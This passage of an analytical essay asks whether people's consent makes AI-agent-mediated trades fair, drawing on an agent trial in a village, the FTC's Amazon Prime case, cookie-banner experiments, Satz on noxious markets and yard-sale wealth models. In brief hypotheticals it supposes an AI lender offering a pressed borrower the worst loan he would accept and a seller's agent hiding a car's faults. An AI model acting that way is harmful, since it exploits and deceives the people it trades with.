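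In *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, Kosters, Law and Vendrov (2026) describe a village whose residents set up 239 agents. At first, residents used them mainly for practical questions, such as where to find dinner. The agents also negotiated with each other about which residents should meet. Of 9,688 possible connections, the agents proposed 572 to the people concerned, and 147 of these led to a conversation. Both agents and then both people had to approve each introduction, so this system comes closer than Project Deal to passing the accept-or-refuse test.

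Kosters and colleagues don't report any of the trades the organizers had predicted, or any payments to settle disputes over noise or other nuisances. The trial also had no comparison group without agents. It is therefore better evidence that people will let agents arrange introductions than that agents can replace rules.

Making offers so easy to send did cause a problem in the village. After one talk, four or five people messaged Vendrov asking to meet, and arranging the meetings became a chore. A reader commenting on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute had pointed out that some transaction costs are useful, because the effort of overcoming them shows that a person really wants something. The reader gave the example of job applications, which AI makes so easy to customize that employers receive far too many. The village's agents also used up a shared supply of AI credits while each tried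 to help its own user.

Residents also used AI to distribute a community fund of $10,000. They created 82 AI characters with their own values, and the characters estimated how much good each of 35 proposals would do with different amounts of money. A program combined these estimates and awarded $1,000 in each of ten rounds to projects including a sauna, a study of trauma and a bucket hat made from old fishing nets. This process was closer to a social welfare function than to a bargain. The residents didn't confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it. One said their character had voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote.

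Kosters and colleagues think people need ways to inspect, correct and withdraw important decisions that agents make in their name. But asking people brings back some of the delay that Krier hopes to eliminate. When two agents agreed on an introduction, they typically negotiated for 4.9 seconds, but it typically took 20 hours after a match was found for both people to say yes. Few people would want to be asked about a $3 purchase, but 20 hours would be a short wait if Ana's agent were about to lease out her mornings for a year.

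## Human markets in which refusal is not real

When two agents agree on a swap, it may be worth waiting a day for Ana and Ben to approve it, but only if they can really refuse. In many human markets, people have a formal right to refuse but can't easily use it. They may not notice the offer, find out how to opt out, or have a better alternative.

### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime is a paid membership that includes faster delivery and video streaming. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime in June 2023, when membership cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. Prime renews automatically, so it is a negative option, meaning the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges. The standing instructions that Ana might give the workshop's system are similar, and those seemed acceptable if she gave them herself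 and could cancel them. The FTC alleged that millions of people had joined Prime without knowing it, and that Amazon deliberately made it hard to leave.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), shoppers who weren't Amazon Prime members saw at least one offer to join before they could place an order. In one version, the offer interrupted checkout, and shoppers had to accept or decline it to continue. A prominent orange button signed them up for a free trial. To decline, they had to click a less noticeable blue link, worded as a decision to go without free shipping.

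Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, but cancelling took at least six on a computer and at least eight on a phone. People who had joined through an Amazon television device couldn't cancel on it. On a computer, a member had to find the Prime page, open a menu and click "End Membership", which only opened a page about the benefits the member had used, with links to deals, videos and music. Clicking "Continue to Cancel" opened a page that offered other ways to pay, and clicking it again opened a page with five options. Only the last option, "End Now", ended the membership immediately. The links to deals and the buttons for keeping the membership took people out of the process without cancelling.

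Amazon called this process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the Trojan War, and used it from 2016 until about April 2023. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that, according to internal documents obtained by Insider, cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced it. That figure doesn't distinguish people who gave up from people who saw a better price and decided to stay. A draft memo that the FTC quoted when it amended its complaint is harder to read innocently. The memo rejected "clarifying" the sign-up process because this would cause a "shock" to business performance.

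### What the settlement requires

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) sets disclosure, consent and cancellation requirements for online sellers who use negative options. On September 17, 2025, Judge John Chun found that Amazon had broken the disclosure requirement by taking people's billing details before telling them all the important terms. The two sides settled eight days later, so he never ruled on whether the cancellation process was also unlawful.

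The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) requires Amazon to pay a $1 billion penalty and put another $1.5 billion into a fund for customers. Amazon must give people a clear button for declining Prime, show the price and the automatic renewal on the sign-up page, and get their express consent before charging them. People must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, and the process must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming". This wording leaves some room for argument because the order doesn't set a maximum number of clicks.

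Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, except where the order says otherwise. It told GeekWire that it and its executives "have always followed the law" and that it works hard to make joining and leaving simple.

The order also needed a way to tell, years later, who had really agreed, a problem that any AI system relying on consent might face. It used people's behaviour as evidence. Someone who joined through one of the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025, and never used more than three Prime benefits in a 12-month period, gets their fees back automatically, up to $51. People who used up to ten can file a claim, including people who tried to cancel and failed, but anyone who used more gets nothing.

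This is a reasonable rough test, because a person who pays for fast delivery and hardly uses it probably didn't mean to buy it. But it can miss people who joined by accident and shop at Amazon every week, since they would have used the benefits without knowing they were paying for them. The payments are also small. The FTC estimates that the practices affected 35 million people, so the fund comes to about $43 per person, and $51 covers less than four months at the monthly price. Any money left in the fund goes back to Amazon.

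The case also took a long time. The privacy group EPIC and others had drawn attention to the same designs more than four years before the settlement, according to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). By the time of the settlement, many of the people affected had been paying for months or years.

A general rule might have worked faster. In 2024, the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule for subscriptions, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, six days before it was due to take effect. The court objected to how the FTC made the rule. Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025) explains that the FTC had skipped an economic analysis that the law requires for rules affecting the economy by $100 million or more.

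The decision brought back a rule from 1973. That rule covers only prenotification plans, such as book clubs that announce each month's book and send it unless the member says no, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. On March 11, 2026, the FTC restarted the rulemaking by asking the public whether and how to change the rule, with comments due by April 13, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Meanwhile, the FTC continues to enforce ROSCA. If it adopts a new rule on subscriptions, that rule will replace the settlement's requirements for how Amazon sells Prime and could be stricter or looser than they are.

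### Consent banners

The FTC could show that Amazon made leaving slower than joining, but not exactly how many people stayed because of it. Researchers have measured the effect of a similar design in the pop-ups that ask web users to accept tracking. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required since 2018 that consent be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give.

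Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested what happens when a website moves the "reject all" button. They used a browser extension to add pop-ups to the sites that 40 people in the United States visited during their normal browsing. Each person saw several designs, four times each. Some designs had "accept all" and "reject all" on the first page, while others had only "accept all" there, so refusing required clicking through to another page.

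Removing the reject button from the pop-up's first page raised the acceptance rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. For pop-ups that blocked the website until people answered, the estimate was 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 29. Blocking the website made no difference to the acceptance rate compared with running the pop-up along the edge of the screen, although people ignored the second kind much more often. Listing the companies that wanted data on the first page lowered the acceptance rate by 20 points.

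Suppose half of all visitors accept when the first page has both buttons, and 72% accept when it has no reject button. If removing the button leads nobody to switch from accepting to refusing, 22 of every 72 acceptances, or about 31%, come from people who would have refused had the button been there. The website's records would show only that 72% accepted.

The sample was small, and nearly all the participants were young and university-educated. They had also received instructions on how the pop-ups worked. Nouwens and colleagues think this makes the results a best case, since most people know less about privacy. But the participants lived in the United States, so Europeans who had seen thousands of these pop-ups might have behaved differently.

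Larger experiments by Utz and colleagues found that other details matter too. According to Nouwens and colleagues, pre-ticking the boxes for tracking raised the share of people who accepted from 0.16% to 83.55%. A tick is unlikely to have changed what so many people wanted. Most probably left the boxes as they found them, so both figures are weak evidence of their preferences. People were also more likely to accept when they had only two choices than when they had a longer list. According to a review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), these experiments involved more than 80,000 users. The experiments support the broader finding that design changes consent, but they don't directly repeat the test of the missing button.

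The law had little effect on these designs at first. In 2019, Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 popular British websites for three basic requirements: users had to do something to consent, rejecting took no more clicks than accepting, and no optional boxes were ticked in advance. Only 11.8% met all three. In *Circumvention by design*, Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020) examined 300 consent notices on news sites by hand and, according to the 2023 review, found manipulative designs on 297.

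Regulators eventually acted on some of this. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions that Google was fined €150 million for showing users a reject option only after they clicked past the first page. The EU's Digital Services Act also restricted manipulative interfaces but, according to the 2023 review, left the GDPR unchanged.

Better buttons wouldn't solve everything. The typical site in the British sample listed 315 companies that might receive a visitor's data, and reading an average site's descriptions of them would have taken about 32 minutes. In the experiment, only 17 of 1,280 answers chose particular companies or purposes. Nouwens and colleagues suggest handing such detailed choices to someone or something the user trusts, such as a browser agent. This favours AI, because an agent that can read 315 descriptions in a second and click six times could make refusal much easier. But the user would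 then need to know whether the agent was refusing the right things.

### Satz's noxious markets

A designer can move a button, but this wouldn't help someone who understands a terrible offer perfectly well and accepts it because everything else is worse. The philosopher Debra Satz calls some markets of this kind noxious. In her 2010 book *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, she gives four marks of one:

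- *Weak agency.* Some of the people trading lack important information, or others trade on their behalf.
- *Vulnerability.* Some people need the trade so badly, or have so little power, that they will accept almost any terms.
- *Extreme harm to individuals.* The trade leaves someone destitute or badly damages their basic interests.
- *Extreme harm to society.* The market undermines people's ability to live together as equals.

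Satz's test for noxious markets looks at weak agency, vulnerability and two kinds of harm, though a market can be noxious without having all four. The first two concern how people come to trade and the harms concern the results, so the test is partly procedural and partly outcome-based. In *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, Satz (2023) gives used cars and subprime lending as examples of poor information, and price gouging after a disaster as an example of unequal power. She also argues that a market in votes would be wrong even if everyone in it were well informed and equally powerful, because it would undermine the principle of one person, one vote.

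Suppose a farmer owes a moneylender $2,000 and will lose his land if he doesn't pay by Friday. A broker offers him $2,000 for a kidney. The farmer's agency is weak if the broker knows much more than he does about the operation and how it might affect his ability to do heavy work. He is vulnerable because he must pay by Friday, while the broker can easily find another seller. He could suffer extreme harm if his remaining kidney fails and he can't afford treatment.

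Less obviously, a kidney market can also harm people who don't want to sell, by making their other options worse. Satz argued in her 2010 book that where many people sell kidneys, moneylenders begin to treat a kidney as security for a loan. A neighbour who would never sell one may then find it harder to borrow, because lenders can now hold his refusal against him.

### When a ban removes the best option

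The usual reply is that a ban would not pay the farmer's debt. If he would rather sell a kidney than lose his land, a government that forbids the sale leaves him with the option he thinks is worse. It may also be condescending to tell him he can't know his own interests, especially if the people who say so have never been that poor.

Satz accepts part of this. She notes that a black market in kidneys thrives even though selling them is illegal in almost every country, so a ban may only drive the trade underground. A seller on the black market has no contract to enforce and may get no care after the operation. Satz wants governments to address the poverty, ignorance or lack of power behind such trades with measures aimed at the particular problem. For the farmer, this could mean cheaper credit or protection for his land if he goes bankrupt.

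The reply is strong if the farmer understands the risks and his choice affects nobody else. It's weaker if he has misjudged the operation, because the sale might then not be his best option. It also leaves out the neighbour who can no longer borrow. The ban might let him borrow again, since lenders would have less reason to count on a sale they couldn't openly arrange.

Even if a ban would make the farmer worse off, his acceptance doesn't show that the terms are fair. Suppose he would accept anything above $1,500 and is paid $2,000, while the patient pays the broker $30,000. The farmer gains $500 by his own judgment, and the broker can keep up to $28,000, minus the cost of the surgery. A minimum price could get the farmer better terms without taking away his option to sell, as long as it wasn't so high that it drove buyers away. But whoever set the minimum would be judging the deal partly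 by its result, which a purely procedural criterion is supposed to avoid.

An AI lender could create a similar problem without a broker or an operation. If it could predict that Ben had to pay his rent by Friday, it could offer him the worst loan he would still accept. It could do this even if he understood every word of the contract and could decline with one click.

### Hidden quality

Some people could refuse a deal without hardship but don't know enough to choose well. In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how this can destroy a market in used cars (a lemon is a bad car). In his numerical example, with dollar amounts added here, owners know the quality of their own cars, which are worth between $0 and $20,000 to them, spread evenly over that range. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should change hands. But buyers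 know only the average quality of the cars on sale.

| Price | Cars that owners will sell | Average worth to owners | Average worth to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | All of them | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| $15,000 | Those worth up to $15,000 | $7,500 | $11,250 |
| $10,000 | Those worth up to $10,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| $4,000 | Those worth up to $4,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |

At $20,000, a buyer would get a car worth $15,000 on average, so nobody buys. If the price drops to $15,000, owners of the best cars withdraw them, and the average car on sale is worth only $11,250 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on sale is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody trades, even though each trade could have made both sides better off.

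Everyone in this market has a real right to refuse, and buyers have good reason to use it. Someone reading a log of offers and refusals would find nothing wrong. If some buyers don't realize that the good cars are gone, they will accept offers and lose money, and the log would record that they agreed.

Revealing a car's quality helps. A mechanic could inspect the car, or the owner could promise to pay for repairs. If the owner of a sound car expects the promise to cost $200 and the owner of a lemon expects it to cost $6,000, only the owner of the sound car is likely to make it. An AI agent could also help by checking a car's repair history, but the seller's agent might get just as good at hiding problems.

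The agent itself can be a bad product whose flaws the buyer can't see. In Anthropic's experiment, people whose agents got them worse deals mostly didn't notice. If buyers can't tell a careful agent from a careless one, a company that spends more to make a careful agent can't charge more for it, and may stop making it.

In some markets, such as health insurance, buyers know more than the seller. Satz notes that if people may go without insurance, healthy people are more likely to opt out. The average cost of covering those who remain then rises, so the price goes up and more people leave. She gives this as an example of her view that removing an option can sometimes make everyone better off. The case is awkward for an accept-or-refuse standard because the right to refuse causes the problem.

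### Lock-in and single suppliers

The value of refusing also depends on how many other people make offers. Adam Smith thought markets made people freer by replacing a worker's dependence on one powerful lord with trade among a thousand customers, none of whom had much power over him. Satz cites this as a benefit of markets, but the benefit disappears if the market has only one seller.

Suppose Ana earns $900 a month if she can use a workshop and $400 if she can't. If there is only one workshop in town, its owner can charge her almost $500, and she will still be better off accepting. If an equally good workshop opens next door and charges $150, the first owner can't charge much more than $150. Ana has the same right to refuse in both cases, but the second workshop makes that right worth about $350 a month more.

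A person can also start with plenty of options and lose them through lock-in, which happens when leaving a supplier becomes expensive. Suppose Ana chooses between two booking services that both cost $30 a month. After two years, one of them holds all her customer records, and switching would cost her $240 in lost time and missed bookings. If she plans a year ahead, her service can charge up to $20 a month more than its rival before leaving would save her money. A right to take her records with her could cut that cost to $24, and then the service could charge only $2 a month more.

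Competition partly protects Ana if she expects this. Before she signs up, the two services might compete for her future payments by offering the first few months free. But many people don't expect the later price, or can't predict how much they'll come to depend on the service. Personal AI agents may be especially hard to leave, because much of an agent's value to Ana will come from what it has learned about her over the years. A new agent would have to learn this again, even if it were cheaper and more capable.

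Some websites block visitors who don't accept tracking. Nouwens and colleagues say that the legality of these "cookie walls" was still unclear in 2020. A cookie wall on one of a hundred similar recipe sites hardly matters, because visitors can go elsewhere. It matters much more on the only site with local news or an application form for housing.

### A checklist for AI-mediated exchange

Someone's acceptance of an AI-mediated exchange is good evidence that it suits them only if they had a real chance to refuse. The table lists five conditions for a real chance to refuse, with evidence that would show each had failed. The conditions apply both to a single trade and to a standing instruction that lets an agent make trades later.

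| Condition | What it requires | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person knows what they are giving up, what they get and how long it lasts | Many people who accepted can't state the price or the renewal terms the next day; people pay for things they hardly use; independent tests find faults that buyers couldn't see |
| Cost of refusing | Refusing takes no more time, money or effort than accepting | Acceptance drops when the refuse button moves to the first screen; refusing takes more steps; the system keeps asking after a refusal |
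| Outside option | The person can refuse without losing something they can't do without | There is no other supplier; people with fewer alternatives get worse terms; people keep accepting however much the price rises |
| Time to reconsider | The person can think about the offer without further persuasion | Acceptance drops when people answer a day later; the offer expires within minutes for no practical reason; many people try to withdraw soon after accepting |
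| Power to reverse | The person can undo the exchange, or knows beforehand that they can't | Leaving takes longer than joining did; refunds cover only part of the loss; people only learn after accepting that they can't undo the exchange |

No single sign in the table is proof. People may keep buying at a higher price because they love the product, and they may rarely use a gym membership they were happy to buy. Experiments are more convincing. A system could show the refuse button on the first screen to a random half of its users and on the second screen to the rest. The difference in acceptance rates would directly measure how much the button's placement matters. The developer could run this test in an afternoon, but someone independent should see the results, because a company that profits from a confusing page has little reason to publish them.

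How strictly to apply the conditions depends on the stakes. A refund would probably be enough if Ana's agent bought the wrong sandpaper, but nobody can refund a permanent sale of her workshop hours once Ben has planned his week around them. When an exchange can't be reversed, the other four conditions matter more. Time to reconsider also matters more when persuasion is involved, because a talkative system may get someone to accept an offer they would reject the next morning.

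A developer can fix most of these failures by changing the system, for example by explaining the terms, moving a button, adding a waiting period or making cancellation easier. But it usually can't repay the farmer's debt or open a second workshop in Ana's town. When a person's alternatives are very bad, stopping the exchange could leave them worse off, but their acceptance doesn't show that the terms are fair. Someone then has to check the terms directly, for instance by comparing the price with what people pay when they have other choices.

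## Voluntary trades that add up to bad results

Even if Ana has a real chance to refuse every offer, she might never have chosen the combined result of a thousand exchanges.

### A good bet that leaves most people poorer

In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, the mathematician Bruce Boghosian describes a casino game. You put $100 on the table and toss a fair coin. Heads adds 20% to whatever is on the table, and tails removes 17%. You can play as many rounds as you like, but you can't add or remove money between rounds.

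The average gain on the first toss is ½ × $20 − ½ × $17 = $1.50, or 1.5%, so playing seems sensible. But one win and one loss, in either order, multiply a player's money by 1.2 × 0.83 = 0.996, so a player who wins exactly half the time slowly loses money.

After 100 rounds, the average across all players is $100 × 1.015¹⁰⁰, or about $443. The median player, who has won 50 times, has $100 × 0.996⁵⁰, or about $82. The average is much higher because a few players get very lucky. Someone who wins 60 rounds has about $3,300, while someone who wins 40 has about $2. About 54% of players finish with less than they started with.

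A record of this game would show 100 clear offers, each with a positive expected gain and each freely accepted. A player could do better by holding some money back. If she stakes half of what she has each time, one win and one loss multiply her total by 1.1 × 0.915 = 1.0065, and the median after 100 rounds is about $138. So an AI agent could protect Ana from this game by judging the whole series instead of each toss. That works because the casino can always pay, but caution doesn't solve the problem when people can only win what others lose.

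### The yard-sale model

*Distributions of money in model markets of economy* (Chakraborti, 2002) simulated 1,000 traders. At each step, two randomly chosen traders each put in as much money as the poorer one had, then divided the pot at random. After 15 million trades, more than 99% of the traders had nothing. Researchers now call this setup the yard-sale model.

In one of Boghosian's versions, a coin toss decides whether the poorer trader gains 20% of her wealth from the richer one or loses 17% of it. Each trade favours the poorer trader on average, yet one person still ends up with nearly all the wealth.

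Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, give a short proof that one trader ends up with nearly everything in a version of the model where a fair coin decides who gains and the gain and loss are equal. They measure concentration by squaring each person's holding and adding up the squares. Suppose Ana has 30 hours, Ben has 10, and they toss a coin for one hour. The sum of squares starts at 30² + 10² = 1,000. It becomes 31² + 9² = 1,042 if Ana wins and 29² + 11² = 962 if Ben wins, for an average of 1,002. A fair toss therefore raises the sum on average by twice the square of the stake. Since the sum can never exceed the square of the total hours, it can't keep rising this way unless the stakes shrink towards zero, which happens only once a single trader has nearly everything.

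In this version, a trader's chance of ending up with everything equals her starting share. If Ana starts with 40 hours, Ben with 18 and Chloe with 2, their chances are 2/3, 3/10 and 1/30. These chances stay the same if traders always risk a smaller fraction of their wealth. If everyone starts with the same amount, they have equal opportunity, and all but one of them lose nearly everything. Under Rawls's account of fair gambling, even this result would be fair if the starting conditions were fair, which helps explain why he wanted a just background for a whole society.

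The number of trades matters too. Chakraborti's traders each made about 30,000 trades on average, which would take 82 years at one a day. AI agents that traded once a minute would make that many in three weeks. Who trades with whom also matters. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) reports that Börgers and Greengard found that when people trade only with their neighbours in a network, wealth can end up with several rich traders, none of whom are neighbours. A system that let everybody trade with everybody else would remove that separation.

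### What redistribution changes

Suppose that after every trade, the government takes a fraction χ of everyone's wealth and shares it out equally. Börgers and Greengard point out that everyone then has at least χ/N of the total, where N is the number of people, so even a tiny tax stops one person from owning everything. But with three members and 60 hours, a 1% rate guarantees each member only 0.01 × 60/3 = 0.2 hours. Guaranteeing the cooperative's floor of 10 hours this way would require a 50% rate, although members would often have more than the guaranteed amount.

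The kind of tax also matters. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) cites a proof by Bouleau and Chorro that, in models like this one, income taxes alone don't prevent total concentration of wealth. This may be because people who are nearly broke have little to stake, so their trades produce hardly any income to tax. Economic growth doesn't necessarily prevent concentration either. In *Mean-field theory of an asset exchange model with economic growth* (2021), everyone's wealth grows if enough of the new wealth is spread widely, but otherwise wealth still concentrates.

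Boghosian's group also gave richer traders an advantage, to represent benefits such as cheaper loans and better financial advice. If this advantage, ζ, is greater than the rate of redistribution, χ, a vanishingly small fraction of people ends up with 1 − χ/ζ of all wealth. The values that best fit US household wealth in 2016 were χ = 0.036 and ζ = 0.050, which give a share of 28%, ignoring a separate adjustment for debt. If rich people had better AI agents than everyone else, ζ would presumably rise.

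### Whether ordinary trade works like this

Boghosian argues that these models undermine the view that people are responsible for their economic outcomes simply because they traded voluntarily. His group's full model matches three decades of US wealth data to within a sixth of a percent. The economist Gabriel Zucman told The Pudding (2022) that the yard-sale model "seems relevant as a simple statistical model". But a good match to the final distribution doesn't show that trades of this kind produced it. Wagner (2025) writes in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* that such models still lack robust empirical support.

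A more basic objection is that the people in the model are gambling. When Ana buys a chisel, she prefers the chisel and the seller prefers the money, so both are better off. In *Emergent Statistical Wealth Distributions in Simple Monetary Exchange Models*, the economist Thomas Lux calls an earlier model of this type a "burglar economy" and notes that anyone even slightly averse to risk would refuse to take part. Real economies also produce new wealth, while the model only moves it around. *Kinetic models of immediate exchange* (2015) responds by showing that some related models can include production and consumption and still yield the original equations, but it acknowledges that nobody has a satisfactory account of what happens in each trade.

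Börgers and Greengard suggest that the transfers could be errors, such as overpaying because of incomplete information. This can happen even in a trade that benefits both sides. Suppose Ben sells Ana a used bench that is worth $40 to him and $60 to her, when similar benches cost $50. If she pays $57, she is still $3 better off by her own valuation, but she has $7 less than if she had paid the usual price. People in Anthropic's experiment mostly didn't notice when a weaker agent got them a worse deal. If the same people have the weaker agents each time, these errors will fall on them repeatedly rather than at random.

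Lux describes a model by Silver, Slud and Takamoto in which wealth becomes unequal even without errors. People own two goods and trade them at a single market price. Their tastes change at random each period, and they trade only to get a mix they now prefer. Wealth settles into a stable, unequal distribution in which nobody owns everything.

Suppose each member of the workshop permanently owns 10 morning hours and 10 later hours a week. In spring, Ana wants mornings to make up 90% of the value of her hours, Ben wants 50% and Chloe wants 10%. Supply and demand balance when one morning hour trades for one later hour. By summer, all three want 80%, so a later hour is worth only a quarter of a morning hour.

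| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 morning, 10 later | 10 morning, 10 later | 10 morning, 10 later |
| After the spring trades | 18 morning, 2 later | 10 morning, 10 later | 2 morning, 18 later |
| After the summer trades | 14.8 morning, 14.8 later | 10 morning, 10 later | 5.2 morning, 5.2 later |

Ana finishes with 29.6 hours and Chloe with 10.4. Nobody overpaid, everyone faced the same prices, and each trade left Chloe better off by her tastes at the time. She was unlucky that everyone later wanted what she had sold.

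So part of the yard-sale result still holds despite the objection. Trade that is fair and helps everyone involved can still turn equal shares into unequal ones, and changing preferences are enough to cause this. The result where one person gets everything seems to need something more, such as repeated wagers or compounding errors. When Lux gave some traders monopoly power, inequality increased, but extreme fortunes still didn't appear. He suspects that such fortunes come mainly from risky investments that happen to succeed.

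### Harm to people outside the bargain

Externalities, like the dust on Chloe's varnish, can also add up. Suppose the cooperative has 100 members, and each swap lets two of them run noisy machines when it suits them. A swap is worth $5 to each of the two, but the noise costs each of the other 98 members 20 cents, or $19.60 in total. If every member takes part in one swap, each gains $5 but loses $9.80 to the noise from the other 49 swaps. Everyone ends up $4.80 worse off, even though every swap was voluntary.

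A right to refuse doesn't help much. If Ana turns down her own swap, she loses the $5 and still has to listen to everyone else's machines. A charge of $19.60 per swap would work better, because members would make only the swaps worth more to them than the harm to others.

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, a forum essay by an economist who generally favours free markets, describes how this problem gets harder to solve as the harm spreads over distance and time. A noisy bakery can compensate its neighbours with money or free bread. If it pollutes the whole city's air, a government has to step in, and if it pollutes the world's, governments have to cooperate. If the harm arrives decades later, politicians have little reason to act. The essay argues that the risk of human extinction from AI combines all these difficulties, and that people also disagree about whether the harm is real. An AI company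 that slows down gives up profits now and may be overtaken by a rival. The essay suggests letting the companies agree to slow down together, but one reader replied that each would have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

### Goods that nobody pays for

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a dust extractor costs $90 and is worth $50 to each of the three members of the original workshop. Nobody would buy it alone, but if they split the cost, each pays $30 and gains $20. Chloe would do even better if Ana and Ben paid $45 each, because she would gain the full $50. Each of them has the same reason to wait for the others, so they may never buy it.

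Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies this to things that people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. In its main example, 10 billion people have $10,000 each. A person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what she spends on basic needs, y is what she spends on luxuries that matter only to her, and g is what everyone together spends on a good that they all value slightly. If people act separately, each spends $400 on basics, $9,600 on luxuries and nothing on the shared good, for a score of 20 + 240 = 260. If they all act together, each spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good. This raises $99 trillion, and everyone's score is 10 + 495 = 505.

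But someone who kept her own money while everyone else paid would score about 755. So if people are free to stay out of the agreement, each does best by staying out, even if AI agents almost eliminate the cost of negotiating, as Krier hopes.

Forethought considers contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. If everyone must sign, one stubborn or confused person can stop the project. If 90% is enough, any one signature will almost never decide the outcome, so people have little reason to sign. In the long run, people might alter their values so that nobody could ask them to contribute. Forethought tentatively prefers a government that taxes people to fund the shared goods they vote for, with power spread widely among the people.

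A tax like this makes some people pay for a good they refused to fund, including people who don't value it at all. Forethought also accepts that a majority might fund something harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And many people seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes regardless of how much good it would do, in which case better coordination wouldn't lead them to give more. The argument depends on what people turn out to want, but it gives good reason to think that voluntary contracts alone won't fund everything people would like to have.

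### People who cannot take part

Voluntary trades can harm future people, who can't yet sign a contract or pay a tax. Suppose the three members of a workshop have saved $9,000 to repair its roof. They agree to take $3,000 each instead, and ten years later the next members, who had no say in that decision, face a $30,000 repair.

Markets can sometimes protect people who arrive later. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years. He has a reason to fix it even if he plans to sell this year, because buyers will pay more for a sound roof. If members of Ana's cooperative could sell their places, and buyers could inspect the building, she would lose money by neglecting its roof. But this works only for things that someone owns and can sell, so it does little to protect a stable climate.

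Where there is no buyer, the cooperative could appoint a representative for future members and let her block decisions that would harm them. She couldn't ask them what they want, and their preferences will depend partly on what current members do. She would probably have to focus on things almost anyone would need, such as a sound roof and clean air.

### People whose work nobody needs

Some people can take part in bargaining but have little to bargain with. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could eventually happen to nearly everyone. In their view, economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people's work. If AI can do the work more cheaply, they argue, people lose the influence their work gave them, and their votes and purchases also have less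 influence.

A company replaces workers with AI because its competitors are doing so, and its customers choose the cheaper product. Nobody has to seize power or break a rule for this to end badly. About 60% of US national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If people lose their wages, they can buy less, and businesses have less reason to make what they want. Governments have historically needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either.

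Suppose a furniture company makes $1,000 a day with Ana's help and $700 without it. It loses $300 a day if she refuses to work, so she can bargain for a wage of almost that much. If an AI system can then do her job for $40 a day, the company will pay her at most $40. She is as free to refuse as before, but refusing now costs the company only $40 a day, so she has less to bargain with than a person making a desperate sale, who at least has something the buyer wants.

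Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In the milder one, people remain wealthy, perhaps by owning shares or receiving a basic income, but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

One reply is that machines have replaced workers for centuries and most people have become better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to others, while AI may eventually do nearly all mental work. They illustrate this with a simplified model in which wages rise and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages wouldn't be very reassuring. But the model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero. *Why do we need social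 singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios of this kind rely on uninterrupted technological progress. If people kept even a few important jobs that AI couldn't do, they would keep some bargaining power.

A stronger reply is that ownership can let people keep their influence after they lose their jobs. Retired people do little paid work, but they still have power through their savings, pensions and votes. If everyone owned a share of the AI economy, they could live on the income without anyone needing their labour. However, someone has to enforce their ownership, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property and revoked rights before. Retired people have also always lived alongside workers whom the state needed, and many of those workers expected to retire one day.

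People would also probably notice what was happening and try to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think that companies would use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and the law, which would make a response harder. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a response would fail. They identify a real weakness in relying on people's usefulness to protect them, but their argument is less convincing as a prediction.

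### Floors, taxes, representatives and vetoes

The right to accept or refuse each trade wouldn't solve any of these problems by itself. The cooperative could add four kinds of protection, some of which rely more on judging results than others.

| Protection | Whom it helps | Does it require judging outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Members who lose out through a series of trades, or who have little to sell | Yes, because someone must choose a minimum share |
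| Tax | Members who lose out as holdings concentrate, people harmed by others' trades, and anyone who benefits from a public good | Partly, because someone must set the rate |
| Representation | Future members and others who can't take part | Mostly, if the representative can't ask them what they want |
| Veto | People who would be harmed and know about it in time | No, unless it applies only above a certain level of harm |

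A floor is outcome-based because it applies however freely a member traded her hours away. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar limits for AI development, including social and environmental boundaries and caps on resource use. Such limits would matter most if AI-run businesses were outbidding people for energy, because a guaranteed income wouldn't help much if the price of electricity kept rising faster than the income did.

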